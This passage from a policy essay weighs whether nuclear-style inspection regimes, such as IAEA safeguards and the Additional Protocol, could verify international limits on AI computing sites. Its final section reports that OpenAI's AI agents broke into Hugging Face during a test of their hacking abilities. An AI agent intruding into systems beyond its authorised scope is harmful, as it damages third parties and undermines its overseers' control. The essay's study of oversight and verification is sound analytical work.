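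Neither the United States nor China seems likely to sign this agreement. Each would have to promise not to treat a proportionate attack on its own data centers as a provocation. Each could also block a finding against itself, so in practice they would still have to rely on deterring each other.

Baker and colleagues suggest a milder approach, in which a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself and members could presume that the state was hiding a more serious one. For unclear cases, they propose steps ranging from requests for clarification to closer investigation, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. The Oxford report leaves negotiators to decide whether to build enforcement into the agreement and where to put the shared data center, since its location would affect what happened if one side left.

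The presumption seems the most useful of these ideas, because refusing an inspection would have consequences without anyone having to prove what was inside the building. It would work best if many states accepted inspections, so that a refusal stood out.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Critics rejected the comparison before any of these proposals appeared. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the two technologies are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives more specific reasons. People can copy technical knowledge and trained models endlessly, while nuclear programs depend on scarce materials. Each improvement in AI brings some advantage, whereas a state either has a bomb or doesn't. Future models may also need less computing than today's.

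The point about copying is right, but it is a stronger objection to controls on finished models than to inspection of the sites that make them. The argument about gradual advantage is a more serious objection to inspection. A government gains little from a quarter of the plutonium needed for a bomb, but it might gain something from training a model slightly over the limit, so small violations would be more tempting and any threshold more arbitrary.

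Brundage defends the comparison in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, arguing that compute is easier to monitor. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Egypt and Saudi Arabia could always find another country willing to sell them reactors, which has weakened the Additional Protocol. The concentration of chip production could prevent the same problem with AI. The draft treaty would let only members buy AI chips, a condition that would hold for as long as the United States and its partners controlled the supply. But China is building its own chip industry, and if it competed with the United States for customers, buyers could play them off against each other, as buyers of reactors have done.

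Brundage also concedes that good inspectors can establish what a state is doing but can't determine how other countries will respond. Few people doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but other countries still bombed Iran.

Inspection of AI computing sites would have to start with the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The nuclear system lets these two countries and the other three nuclear-weapon states choose what to show inspectors. The Additional Protocol is a poor precedent because the American national security exclusion could cover any data center the government cared about, and China admits no inspectors under its version.

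Treaties in which rivals inspected each other are better precedents. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for 13 years. ABACC is another example, since Argentina and Brazil accepted from each other much of what they had refused under the NPT. Both cases suggest that strong or proud states will admit inspectors when they get the same rights in return.

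*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, draws on past arms control to recommend starting with oversight between one government and one AI company while laying the groundwork for a larger institution. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research center on disarmament, reports that international bodies have used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. It recommends continuous monitoring of compute, with site visits as a backup. That makes sense for declared data centers, but cameras installed there can't find undeclared ones.

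**Private owners.** Companies own most of the data centers, so an agreement on compute that copied the Protocol's "every reasonable effort" clause for private sites would excuse the sites that matter most. The draft treaty has no such clause. The proposal suggests that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation, though owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. It also notes that American nuclear power stations already have two resident government inspectors each. Those inspectors are American, however, and Congress was slow to let foreign ones into private companies under the Protocol.

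Computing leaves nothing like the uranium particles that exposed some of Iraq's hidden work. If a government emptied a secret data center before a visit, inspectors could tell from the remaining cables and cooling equipment what the building was, but not what had been computed there. The government could remove the trained model on a few hard drives.

Inspectors would have to use indirect evidence, such as sales records, electricity use and former employees. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, whose power lines could disguise a data center. Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 IAEA methods in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and found that a public database of news, papers, patents and shipping records would be among the easiest to copy, because nobody has to consent to it. The IAEA has a similar system that collects new material twice a day. Reading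 published papers led the agency to Egypt's unreported experiments, so the method can work on careless governments. It would be less useful against a government that had stopped its scientists from publishing.

In 1997 governments added the Protocol to safeguards agreements that many states had been applying for decades, through an agency that already had inspectors and a Board. AI computing has no such agreements or agency. Krawec rates mandatory hardware inventories, the equivalent of the IAEA's oldest reports, as having low feasibility because they need a central body to receive them, and rates voluntary reporting by companies as more feasible. An agency for AI computing would therefore have to win agreement to basic accounting and to wide access at roughly the same time, whereas nuclear negotiators secured them more than 25 years apart.

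In a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin treats verification, states' self-interest and the technology's benefits as three hard limits on any attempt to govern AI. On this view, some approaches would do more harm than good. A treaty that checked only declared sites could be one of them, if it persuaded cautious governments to hold back while others cheated.

### In the founding treaty or an optional protocol?

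Negotiators could write access to suspected sites into the first agreement, or begin with registers and declarations and leave wider access to a later protocol that states could choose to join.

The Additional Protocol's history is a reason to make inspections of AI computing sites mandatory from the start. Governments made the protocol voluntary, so Egypt, Argentina and Brazil can refuse it without breaking any rule, and they often say so. Other states can negotiate a substitute, as Saudi Arabia did.

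The Biological Weapons Convention is a more discouraging precedent. It had no inspections when it came into force, and governments later tried to negotiate a protocol to add them. The talks failed partly over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a US magazine on security policy. AI companies would raise all of these objections. Governments agreed to the nuclear Protocol because Iraq's secret nuclear programme had alarmed them, and they can't count on a similar shock to prompt an agreement on AI.

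A voluntary protocol would also be less useful for an AI agreement that depends on two countries than in a system with nearly 190 members, where most will probably join and the rest will stand out. Neither country will accept wide access unless the other does, so if one refuses, there will be no wide access in either.

The nuclear system advanced by starting small. States reached consensus on the 1971 safeguards text because it tightly limited inspectors, and the freedom not to sign helped the Additional Protocol win approval in 1997. If the choice had been compulsory inspections or none, Germany might have kept resisting, and Brazil and Egypt would probably have blocked a consensus.

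Another reason to wait is that negotiators today would be writing access rules for methods that do not work yet. They could include a provision for future methods, as the Protocol does for wide-area sampling, but the IAEA seems never to have used that provision. Two or three years of registers and joint trials would show inspectors what they need and give companies some evidence that their secrets are safe. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest a gradual path, in which the United States and China exchange confidential information about their data centers and test inspection methods on each other before signing the full agreement.

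I find the case for putting inspection rights in the founding treaty stronger for the United States and China. They need the right to visit suspected sites from the day the limits take effect, because without it neither would have much reason to trust the other's register. The treaty could state the right and leave the methods to annexes that a technical body could revise. Voluntary disclosures could come earlier, because they don't require either side to accept limits. A country with a few hundred chips has little to inspect, so for other countries an optional protocol might be enough at first, provided that large shipments of chips went only to those that had joined.

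### Have governments had their Iraq?

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, might lead even rival governments to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis had. Something like a near miss happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of the agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

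The break-in supports putting inspectors inside declared sites, where they can see how companies test and contain their models. A government can order that at home without a treaty. The break-in is a weak argument for searching for secret data centers. Iraq's government had hidden its plants from inspectors, but OpenAI's agents were running at a well-known company on computers that nobody had concealed, and a chip register would not have revealed the danger.

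The United States and China also held talks on AI in late 2026, which bear more directly on inspection. One way to judge the talks is to compare them with the early stages of MIRI's gradual path, in which the two governments would open secure channels between their AI officials and confidentially tell each other every year where their most powerful AI systems run. Nothing public suggests that the talks have reached that point, let alone site visits.

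Five months after the break-in, it is too early to judge whether reform will follow. Five months after Iraq admitted to enriching uranium, the IAEA's Board had not yet agreed to any reform. But Hans Blix had already raised special inspections with the Board, and he and his staff kept bringing it drafts for the next five years. Governments have not given any international official the job of drafting such proposals for compute.
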